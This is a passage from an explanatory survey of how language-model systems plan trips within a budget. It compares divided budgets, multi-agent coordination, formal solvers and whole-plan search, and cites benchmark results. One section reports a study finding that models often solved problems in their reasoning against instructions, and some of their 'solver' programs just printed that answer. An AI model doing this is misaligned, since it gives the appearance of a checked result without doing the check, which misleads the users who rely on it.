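A developer can divide a trip's budget among several planners instead of asking one model to keep track of the whole trip. If each planner stays within its share and the shares add up to no more than the total, the finished plan can't exceed the budget. The planners then don't need to compare combinations, but whoever sets the shares has to guess where the money will be most useful.

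### What a fixed split rules out

In the $1,000 trip, the museum ticket takes $40, which leaves $960 for the flight and the hotel. Suppose a coordinator allows $280 for the flight and $680 for the hotel. Those shares cover only flight B, at $250, and the far hotel, at $600. The near hotel, at $690, is $10 over its share, while $30 of the flight share is left over. The traveller could have had flight B and the near hotel for $980, including the museum ticket.

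Another split would allow that plan, but no split allows all three feasible plans. Flight A needs a share of $300 and the near hotel needs $690, for a total of $990, which is $30 more than the $960 available. A split that covered both would let the planners choose them together and exceed the budget, so a fixed split has to exclude one of them before anyone has compared the combinations.

If the budget is the only shared constraint, some split always leads to the best plan. For flight B and the near hotel, that split is $250 for the flight and $690 for the hotel. But the coordinator can reliably set those amounts only if it already has that plan.

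### Daily shares with a common record

*HiMAP-Travel* divides a trip by day. A coordinator chooses the cities and the route, then suggests a share of the budget for each day. A separate planner handles each day, and up to three work at once. Before a planner's choices become final, a conventional program checks them against a shared record of money spent, venues used and means of transport. It rejects any choice that would exceed the total budget or repeat a restaurant. The coordinator and the planners are all the same model, trained with reinforcement learning.

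The *HiMAP-Travel* conference slides show a week-long trip to Michigan for five people with a budget of $12,700. The table lists the four days for which the slides give both figures.

| Day | Suggested share | Planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,778 | $1,049.00 |
| 2 | $1,778 | $1,081.00 |
| 3 | $1,905 | $1,067.70 |
| 7 | $1,778 | $149.20 |

These shares are only hints. The program enforces only the total, so money that one day doesn't need stays available to the others. If the shares were fixed limits, most of day 7's money would go to waste. The prompts printed in the paper don't give the day planners a share, just the total and an instruction to save. Sharing one total avoids the waste of the $280 and $680 split, but a planner that spends too much can still leave too little for the planners that finish later.

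On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, the system got 52.65% of plans fully right with Qwen3-8B. DeepTravel, a single planner that works through the days in order, got 43.98% with the same model, search tools and training method. The gain was about 11 percentage points on the easier two-thirds of the requests but only 3.4 points on the hardest third, where DeepTravel's results ranged from 13.6% to 38.2% between training runs. Coordination should matter most on the hardest trips, which have more days, cities and special requirements.

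The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of validation plans within budget, 71.23% in one table and 95.2% in another, so the overall pass rates are better evidence than the breakdown by constraint.

### A failed day and its repair

A planner that can't complete its day reports why, including any budget shortfall. The system then cancels every day's choices, and the coordinator tries again, for up to three rounds.

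In one example, eight people have $6,500 for a three-day trip and need accommodation that accepts children under 10. The coordinator first chose Baltimore. The planner for day 2 stopped after ten errors and reported an availability problem and a shortfall of $0. The system suggested cheaper cities or a different trip structure, and told the coordinator that it could not move money between days. The coordinator then chose Salisbury, a smaller city in Maryland, and the planners completed a trip within the budget.

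This repair was typical in changing the destination and leaving the shares alone. Of the 71 changes counted in the paper, 47 replaced a city, 13 reordered the route, 6 switched the means of transport and 5 dropped a city. The paper calls this process bargaining, though the planners don't negotiate over money. Without bargaining, the pass rate on the 180 validation requests fell from 52.78% to 48.9%.

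### A running budget, or several proposals

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a trip among four planners that work in parallel on transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. Each planner follows a behavior tree, a diagram of checks and decisions that determines what the model decides next. When one planner's choice changes its spending, the system updates the budgets of the others. If the combined plan costs too much, the system records that combination as a failure and has the planners make new proposals, up to three times.

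*Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* uses the same four parts in its system, DPPM, but postpones the final choice. Each planner proposes at least two options and is prompted to leave as much money as possible for the others. The system then tries every combination of proposals, or 16 if each planner makes two. It starts each plan with transport and attractions, then adds accommodation and finally meals, checking the constraints along the way.

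For the $1,000 trip, DPPM's planners could propose both flights and both hotels, and the system would then consider all four combinations. But it can't choose a good option that no planner proposed. The instruction to save money makes planners more likely to leave out options that look expensive on their own, such as the $60 shirt that earned a coupon.

The table shows the percentage of TravelPlanner's validation requests that each system got fully right. The last column gives the result when the researchers removed a part that coordinates the planners.

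| System | Base model | Comparison system | Full system | Less coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B | 45.56 (DeepTravel) | 52.78 | 39.8 (no coordinator); 43.2 (no shared record) |
| Behavior Forest | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.00 (a solver-based system) | 91.67 | 75.56 (no coordination between planners) |
| DPPM | Qwen2.5-32B | 36.7 (one planner with the same checks) | 58.9 | 46.1 (only the first proposals combined) |

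The three full systems cannot be compared directly, because their models differ and only DPPM received the travel information with the request. When Behavior Forest also received that information, it scored 94.44%, while DPPM scored 76.7% with the same model.

Coordination helped in every case, but other things mattered too. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step that ranks each planner's own proposals, Behavior Forest fell to 77.78%, almost as large a drop as when they removed coordination. With the older GPT-3.5, Behavior Forest beat the solver-based system by less than one point.

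DPPM fell to 49.4% without the instruction to leave money for others, and its plans broke the budget and minimum-stay rules much more often. It fell to 20.0% without its checks, which are adapted from the benchmark's own scoring code and gave the planners exact feedback on which rules they had broken. An agent planning a real trip may not get such precise feedback.

### When a division should work

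Economists and computer scientists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its *shadow price*, a term that *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) applies to computer memory. If an extra dollar would improve the hotel choice more than the flight choice, the coordinator should move money from the flight budget to the hotel budget. Instead of assigning shares, the coordinator can also announce a price, as in the Lagrange multiplier method described earlier.

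*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) describes a case where using a price achieves the best possible value. Several groups of technologies compete for one labour budget, and each group can mix its technologies in any proportion, so it can use slightly more or less labour as the price changes. *Ready from Day 1* (2026) uses a price to divide warehouse capacity among the policies that manage a company's products.

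On a trip, as with the bag, a price can miss the best plan. Suppose flight A is worth 20 points more to the traveller than flight B and costs $50 more, or 0.4 points per extra dollar. The near hotel is worth 30 points more than the far one and costs $90 more, or 0.33 points per extra dollar. Flight B with the near hotel is the best plan within $1,000. But as the price falls, flight A becomes worth buying before the near hotel does, and adding the near hotel then brings the total to $1,030.

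None of the three travel systems sets a price, but *SOLID* (2025) describes a method that could. Its coordinator sends prices and a draft plan to a language model and an optimisation program, collects their proposals, and repeats the process until they agree.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, prove a more general limit on dividing work. They give each of *N* workers a score for its own part and add a score for each pair of parts that affect each other. Let *L* be the total if every worker got the best score for its own part, *d* the largest number of other parts that any part affects, and *κ* the largest effect that one pair can have. Once no worker can improve its own part by more than 2*dκ*, the expected value of the whole plan is at least

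*L* − (5/2) × *N* × *d* × *κ*.

For one flight and one hotel, the guarantee is *L* − 5*κ*. If the best separate scores add up to 100 and the pair affects the total by at most 1 point, the plan is worth at least 95. But if going over budget makes the whole plan worthless, *κ* has to be about 100, and the guarantee drops to −400, which is too low to be useful, though the actual plan may still be good.

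In theory, dividing a budget should work best when the budget is the only link between the parts, each choice uses a small amount of it, and the coordinator can change the shares after seeing the planners' requests. A two-week trip with many cheap meals and activities comes closer to these conditions than a weekend with one flight and one hotel.

### Conflicts that shares can't express

Some constraints, such as a rule against repeating a restaurant, have no total to divide. *HiMAP-Travel* handles this rule with the shared record. Without the record, the rate of repeated restaurants rose from 7.7% to 34.1%.

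The record covers only the rules its designers included. In one five-day trip, the planner for the last night in Charlotte moved the traveller to a room with a two-night minimum. The plan cost $1,642 of a $1,900 budget and had no other fault. A bigger share of the budget would not have helped, because the planner lacked information about the next day. Minimum stays caused 13.7% of the failures in the paper's largest count, and the proposed fix is to add the number of remaining nights to the record.

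Appointments and travel times would require many more such additions. Yuan and colleagues say that their coordination works mainly through the budget, and they have not tested it on scheduling meetings, where people's availability also matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, add that many tasks cannot be meaningfully divided, and that even when a task can be, the division may not allow a good solution.

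### Is one shared context the real problem?

The designers of these systems think separation helps models meet constraints as well as saving time. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model misses constraints because it has to handle every choice and rule in a single decision space. *HiMAP-Travel* attributes the problem to the growing text, in which search results and earlier plans draw the model's attention away from the budget. On this view, dividing the task helps even though the choices depend on each other, because each planner has less to read and fewer rules to follow.

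*HiMAP-Travel* supports this with results from five-day trips. The single planner was within budget 98% of the time on day 1 but only 42% on day 5, while the team of planners fell only from 99% to 91%. But spending accumulates, so a planner that ignored the budget from the start would also exceed it late in the trip. In an example from the slides, a single planner with $5,500 for five days was overspending before the text had grown long. It spent $5,038.60 on the first two days and finished at $9,358.90.

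DPPM provides better evidence. It was compared with a single planner that used the same model and the same checks, so the checks can't explain the 22.2-point difference. Even when DPPM combined only the first proposals, it scored 46.1%, 9.4 points above the single planner. Extra attempts probably don't explain the difference either, since the single planner's score had levelled off after repeated revisions.

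Earlier results from a team of agents suggest the same conclusion. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, had separate agents handle parts of a trip and left the budget to a final agent that saw all their results. With GPT-4, the agents got 42.68% of 308 test requests fully right, compared with 14.94% for GPT-4 planning alone from information it had been given.

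In *HiMAP-Travel*, dividing the plan among day planners did not help without enough coordination. The day planners scored 39.8% without the coordinator and 43.2% without the shared record, compared with 45.56% for the single planner. The single planner never had access to the record, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the full system's advantage would remain if both had it.

Dividing a trip therefore seems to help weaker models, as long as something still checks how the parts fit together. None of these experiments used a frontier model from late 2026. GPT-5.6, working alone, rarely exceeded the budget in TREK, so dividing the trip could prevent much less overspending.

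## Do external solvers and search make plans jointly valid?

A language model can translate a traveller's request into formulas and have a solver compare the combinations. The resulting plan satisfies all the formulas together, but it helps the traveller only if the formulas match the request and the real prices.

### Translating a request

Suppose a traveller asks for the $1,000 trip and must stay near the museum. A model could translate the request like this:

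| Part of the request | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flight A costs $300 in full, flight B $250 | *flight* = A and *f* = 300, or *flight* = B and *f* = 250 |
| The near hotel costs $690, the far one $600 | *hotel* = near and *h* = 690, or *hotel* = far and *h* = 600 |
| The museum ticket costs $40 and the budget is $1,000 | *f* + *h* + 40 ≤ 1,000 |
| The traveller must stay near the museum | *hotel* = near |

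The last formula requires the near hotel, so *h* is 690. The budget then leaves $270 for the flight, which rules out flight A. The solver returns flight B and the near hotel, and the model or an ordinary program turns this into an itinerary. The solver doesn't have to start with the flight, because a formula can restrict any of the variables in it. When several options remain, the solver tries one and backtracks if it leads to a contradiction.

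If the traveller also insists on flight A, the solver can prove that no combination works. It can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, which is a set of requirements that can't all be met. Here the core contains flight A, the near hotel and the $1,000 limit. It wouldn't include an unrelated requirement, such as breakfast at the hotel. The model can use the core to suggest a change, such as raising the budget to $1,030.

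### Travel planning with a solver

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on TravelPlanner. The model first writes out in English the steps for setting up the problem, then turns each step into code. The code looks up flights, hotels and other options and passes formulas to Z3, a solver that handles logic and arithmetic.

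The table shows the percentage of the 180 validation requests for which each method met each standard. The models working alone received all the travel information with the request.

| Method | All commonsense rules | All the user's hard constraints | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search for a low total cost | 0 | 37.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 17.2 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| o1-preview alone | 15.0 | 37.8 | 10.0 |
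| Mistral Large with the solver | 70.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus with the solver | 95.6 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

On the 1,000 test requests, Claude 3 Opus with the solver got 93.9% of plans fully right. The greedy program met the user's hard constraints as often as o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but it never met all the commonsense rules.

The researchers supplied much of the structure by hand. They wrote three example requests, listed the steps for each in nine sections such as dates and transport, and wrote code for almost all the steps. They also adjusted the prompts using other requests from the training set. The examples cover rules such as not repeating a restaurant, which TravelPlanner requests don't state, as Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*. Part of the solver's advantage may therefore come from being given these rules.

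The method didn't depend on the exact wording of the prompts. When another model paraphrased them, GPT-4 with the solver still got 86.7% of plans right. The method also worked on four new tasks, including a travelling-salesman problem with ten cities. Given one travel example and a short description of each task, GPT-4o with the solver found the best answer in 72% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o using tools without the solver found it in at most 4%.

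With GPT-4, a TravelPlanner request cost $0.74 on average and took about four minutes. Writing the code took most of that time, and the solver took 38 seconds. Only 1.3% of requests reached the 30-minute limit on solving.

Hao and colleagues also tested requests that no plan could meet, using simulated users who refused certain changes. Within ten rounds of suggestions, the system turned 78.6% of 39 impossible Christmas trips into possible ones that the user accepted. Without the solver's reasons for failure, the rate was 63.7%. A model without the solver succeeded on 25.2%, but it had to make all its suggestions at once, so the solver doesn't account for the whole difference.

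### Adding one sentence to the problem

The model's translation may also fail when a request contains an unusual rule. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to two standard kinds of planning problem, rearranging blocks and finding a coin in a house. One constraint required the robot to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. The models either wrote a plan directly or translated the problem for a solver, which the researchers call *formalizing*.

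The added sentence often halved the success rate, whichever method the model used. Even Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, did about 30% worse. Direct planning did better than formalizing overall, both with and without the extra constraints.

Formalizing did hold up better than direct planning when the number of blocks rose to 50. It also held up better when the researchers replaced the names of blocks and actions with nonsense words, which made direct planning collapse. But adding a constraint removed most of this advantage. The success rates of the better DeepSeek models fell by more than half on the large problems, and with nonsense words the success rates of all four models tested fell by two-thirds or more.

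The models made more syntax errors and did worse when they used a later version of PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, even though that version has special syntax for constraints. These tasks have no budgets or prices, so the size of the drop may not carry over to travel. But the results show that a model can formalize a familiar problem well and still fail to add one new rule.

### Correct solutions to the wrong formulas

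A solver can't correct a mistake in the formulas. If the model leaves the transfers out of the flight costs, the solver accepts the $1,030 plan. The model can also make a constraint too strict. If a traveller must take flight A but would only like to stay near the museum, and the model treats both as requirements, the solver will prove that no trip exists, even though flight A with the far hotel is a valid trip at $940.

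Wang and colleagues, who described the heuristic trap in solver code, found that models often translate most but not all of a long list of constraints. If a model includes only seven of nine constraints, the solver finds the best solution for those seven, and that solution may break the other two. Models also sometimes identify the type of problem before they finish reading it, and then use a standard version that lacks the problem's special rules.

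Other mistakes change a condition. *U-Define* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a cook must get at least one snack while cooking. The model's formula required only that the cook get a snack at some time, so a snack after dinner would satisfy it. *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues modelling errors, including constraints that are too weak or too strong and the omission of business rules that nobody stated.

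In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) read 80 programs written by Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. Most errors in meaning came from constraints that the models included but defined wrongly, such as a meeting window that ended at 16 instead of 18. Such a program runs normally and returns a plan, so no error message prompts a correction.

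Missing data can also make the solver's answer wrong. A proof that no trip exists covers only the options the solver received. If a search tool returns ten flights and flight B is the eleventh, the solver will wrongly report that no trip with the near hotel fits the budget.

### Programs that repeat the model's own answer

The model may also solve the problem itself before it writes the program, even when the prompt tells it not to. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking. In 85% of the attempts, the model tried values for the unknowns in its reasoning, often until it had a full answer.

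This was usually harmless duplication, because most programs then searched for the answer again. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the reasoning. Some just printed it, so nothing had checked the combination. When the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that printed its answer were wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently found a correct answer.

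Checking only whether the output is correct won't reveal this problem, because a printed answer passes whenever the model reasoned correctly. Warning the model reduced the solving it did in its reasoning by about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. The researchers replaced names, times and durations with labels such as "T1" and gave the real values only to the finished program. On the two scheduling tasks where they tried this, it cut the tokens spent on solving by 97% without lowering accuracy.

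A travel agent could use the same method by having the model write the budget formula before it sees any prices. The model could not then settle on the cheapest flight while writing the program, though it could still get the formula wrong.

### Improving whole plans

Search doesn't require a formal translation if a program can check finished plans. In Lee and colleagues' Mind Evolution, a language model writes many complete plans and improves them over several generations. A program scores each plan and lists the constraints it breaks. The model then analyses these problems and writes a revised plan, which may combine parts of earlier ones.

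For the $1,000 trip, one plan might pair flight A with the near hotel, and another might pair flight B with the far hotel. Combining the plans can produce flight B with the near hotel in a single step. A planner that changes one element at a time could also reach that combination, but whole-plan search is more useful when a better trip requires several changes at once.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on TravelPlanner's validation requests, with average calls and costs per request at October 2024 prices.

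| Method | Fully correct | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 1 | $0.001 |
| Up to 800 independent attempts | 55.6% | 472 | $0.47 |
| Ten plans, each revised repeatedly | 82.8% | 280 | $2.75 |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 174 | $0.29 |

When Lee and colleagues passed the remaining requests to the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, it solved all of them. On the test set, the two models together solved 999 of 1,000. Mind Evolution used 3.1 million input tokens per request, over 300 times as many as a single attempt, but was still the cheapest of the three search methods.

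The checker's comments contributed much of the improvement. Adding them to an otherwise similar version of the method raised success from 76.1% to 91.1%. The comments also include rules that the request leaves out, which the model never saw in the independent attempts. A person had to write those rules into the checker, as with the solver. If Mind Evolution finds no valid plan after 800 tries, one may still exist.

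### Testing constraints before adopting them

Users don't always state their constraints at the start. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that tries to learn them from comments on its suggestions. TRACE adds one possible constraint at a time, forming a tree in which each branch is a different set of constraints. It then makes several suggestions that fit the new set and adopts the constraint only if no comment contradicts it. This check matters because TRACE never removes a constraint it has adopted.

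Most of the tests involved recommending films and TV programmes. With at most 20 suggestions per user, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for the other methods. With 60 suggestions, the figures were 86% and 48%. The burden falls mainly on the user, who had to comment on about 19 suggestions on average under the 20-suggestion limit. Testing each constraint only once cut this to between four and five, but the success rate fell to 65%.

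Li and colleagues also tried TRACE on 50 TravelPlanner requests, with messages from the benchmark's checker as feedback. It adopted all the required constraints in 84% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Qwen3-4B produced a fully correct plan for only 16% of the requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen3-4B therefore failed mainly at building a plan that fitted the constraints it already had. Without a solver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did almost as well as the earlier solver-based systems, although its prompt stated many of the commonsense rules.

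### Planning at one level and booking at another

A plan can satisfy every formula and still fail when agents carry it out. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026, for a workshop of the ICAPS planning conference) combines a conventional planner with booking agents based on Gemma 4 31B. The planner decides that the traveller will fly, take a taxi and stay in a hotel. The agents then look up the available offers and book them one at a time. Only the agents have access to the total budget.

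If a planned item costs too much, the agent books a cheaper one of the same type. The later steps may then no longer fit, so the system records what the agent booked and replans the rest. It also checks for timing conflicts, such as a taxi that reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. If it finds one, it removes the last booking and makes a new plan.

These repairs don't help when earlier bookings have used up the budget. If the flight agent has booked flight A for a traveller who must stay near the museum, the hotel agent can't find a suitable substitute within the remaining budget. The system would have to cancel the flight, which Daneshi and colleagues suggest but leave to future work. Their paper is a demonstration and gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often this problem occurs.

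Giving each agent a share of the budget would prevent overspending, but the shares could rule out the best trip. It is simpler for the agents to return their offers before booking anything, so a solver can compare complete trips at real prices. This works only if prices stay the same until the agents have booked everything.

### Solver or direct planning?

The most direct comparison of formalizing with direct planning is the 2025 study by Amonkar and colleagues, which tested six models on three kinds of scheduling problem and a logic puzzle. Formalizing did worse in 12 of 16 comparisons for reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others. (The paper's abstract gives the first total as 15.) The better method depended on the task. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, direct planning was better for trips through several cities, and formalizing was better for arranging meetings across town.

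Both methods got worse as problems grew, although formalizing should have an advantage on larger problems because the program grows with the description while the number of combinations grows much faster. In 10 of 12 comparisons outside calendar scheduling, formalizing solved less than half as many problems with the most constraints as with the fewest. It did usually need fewer reasoning tokens.

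These results seem to contradict those of Hao and colleagues, but Hao's team gave the model much more help. They showed it how to encode each kind of travel constraint, while the prompts in the 2025 comparison showed only the format of the answer. They also compared the solver mainly with models that planned poorly on their own.

Newer models need less help with small problems. Amonkar and colleagues (2026) found that the full answers models reached in their reasoning were wrong in 2% of checkable cases for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. Programs that searched independently gave the same answer as the reasoning 88% of the time.

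For the strongest models, finding plan elements that fit together may no longer be the main difficulty. In the TREK tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 failed mainly on unstated needs. A solver would help with those only if someone turned them into formulas. None of these studies compares a frontier model from late 2026 with and without a solver on the same trips.

I expect a solver to help most when a company handles many requests of the same kind, so that people can write and test the formulas once. A solver is also better when the user needs the best plan, or proof that no valid plan exists, and there are too many combinations for a model to compare. Direct planning suits a short trip with vague preferences, where translating the request may be harder than finding a plan. In both cases, a separate program can check the finished plan against the original limits and current prices, but it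 can't catch a wrong claim that no plan exists, because there is no plan to check.
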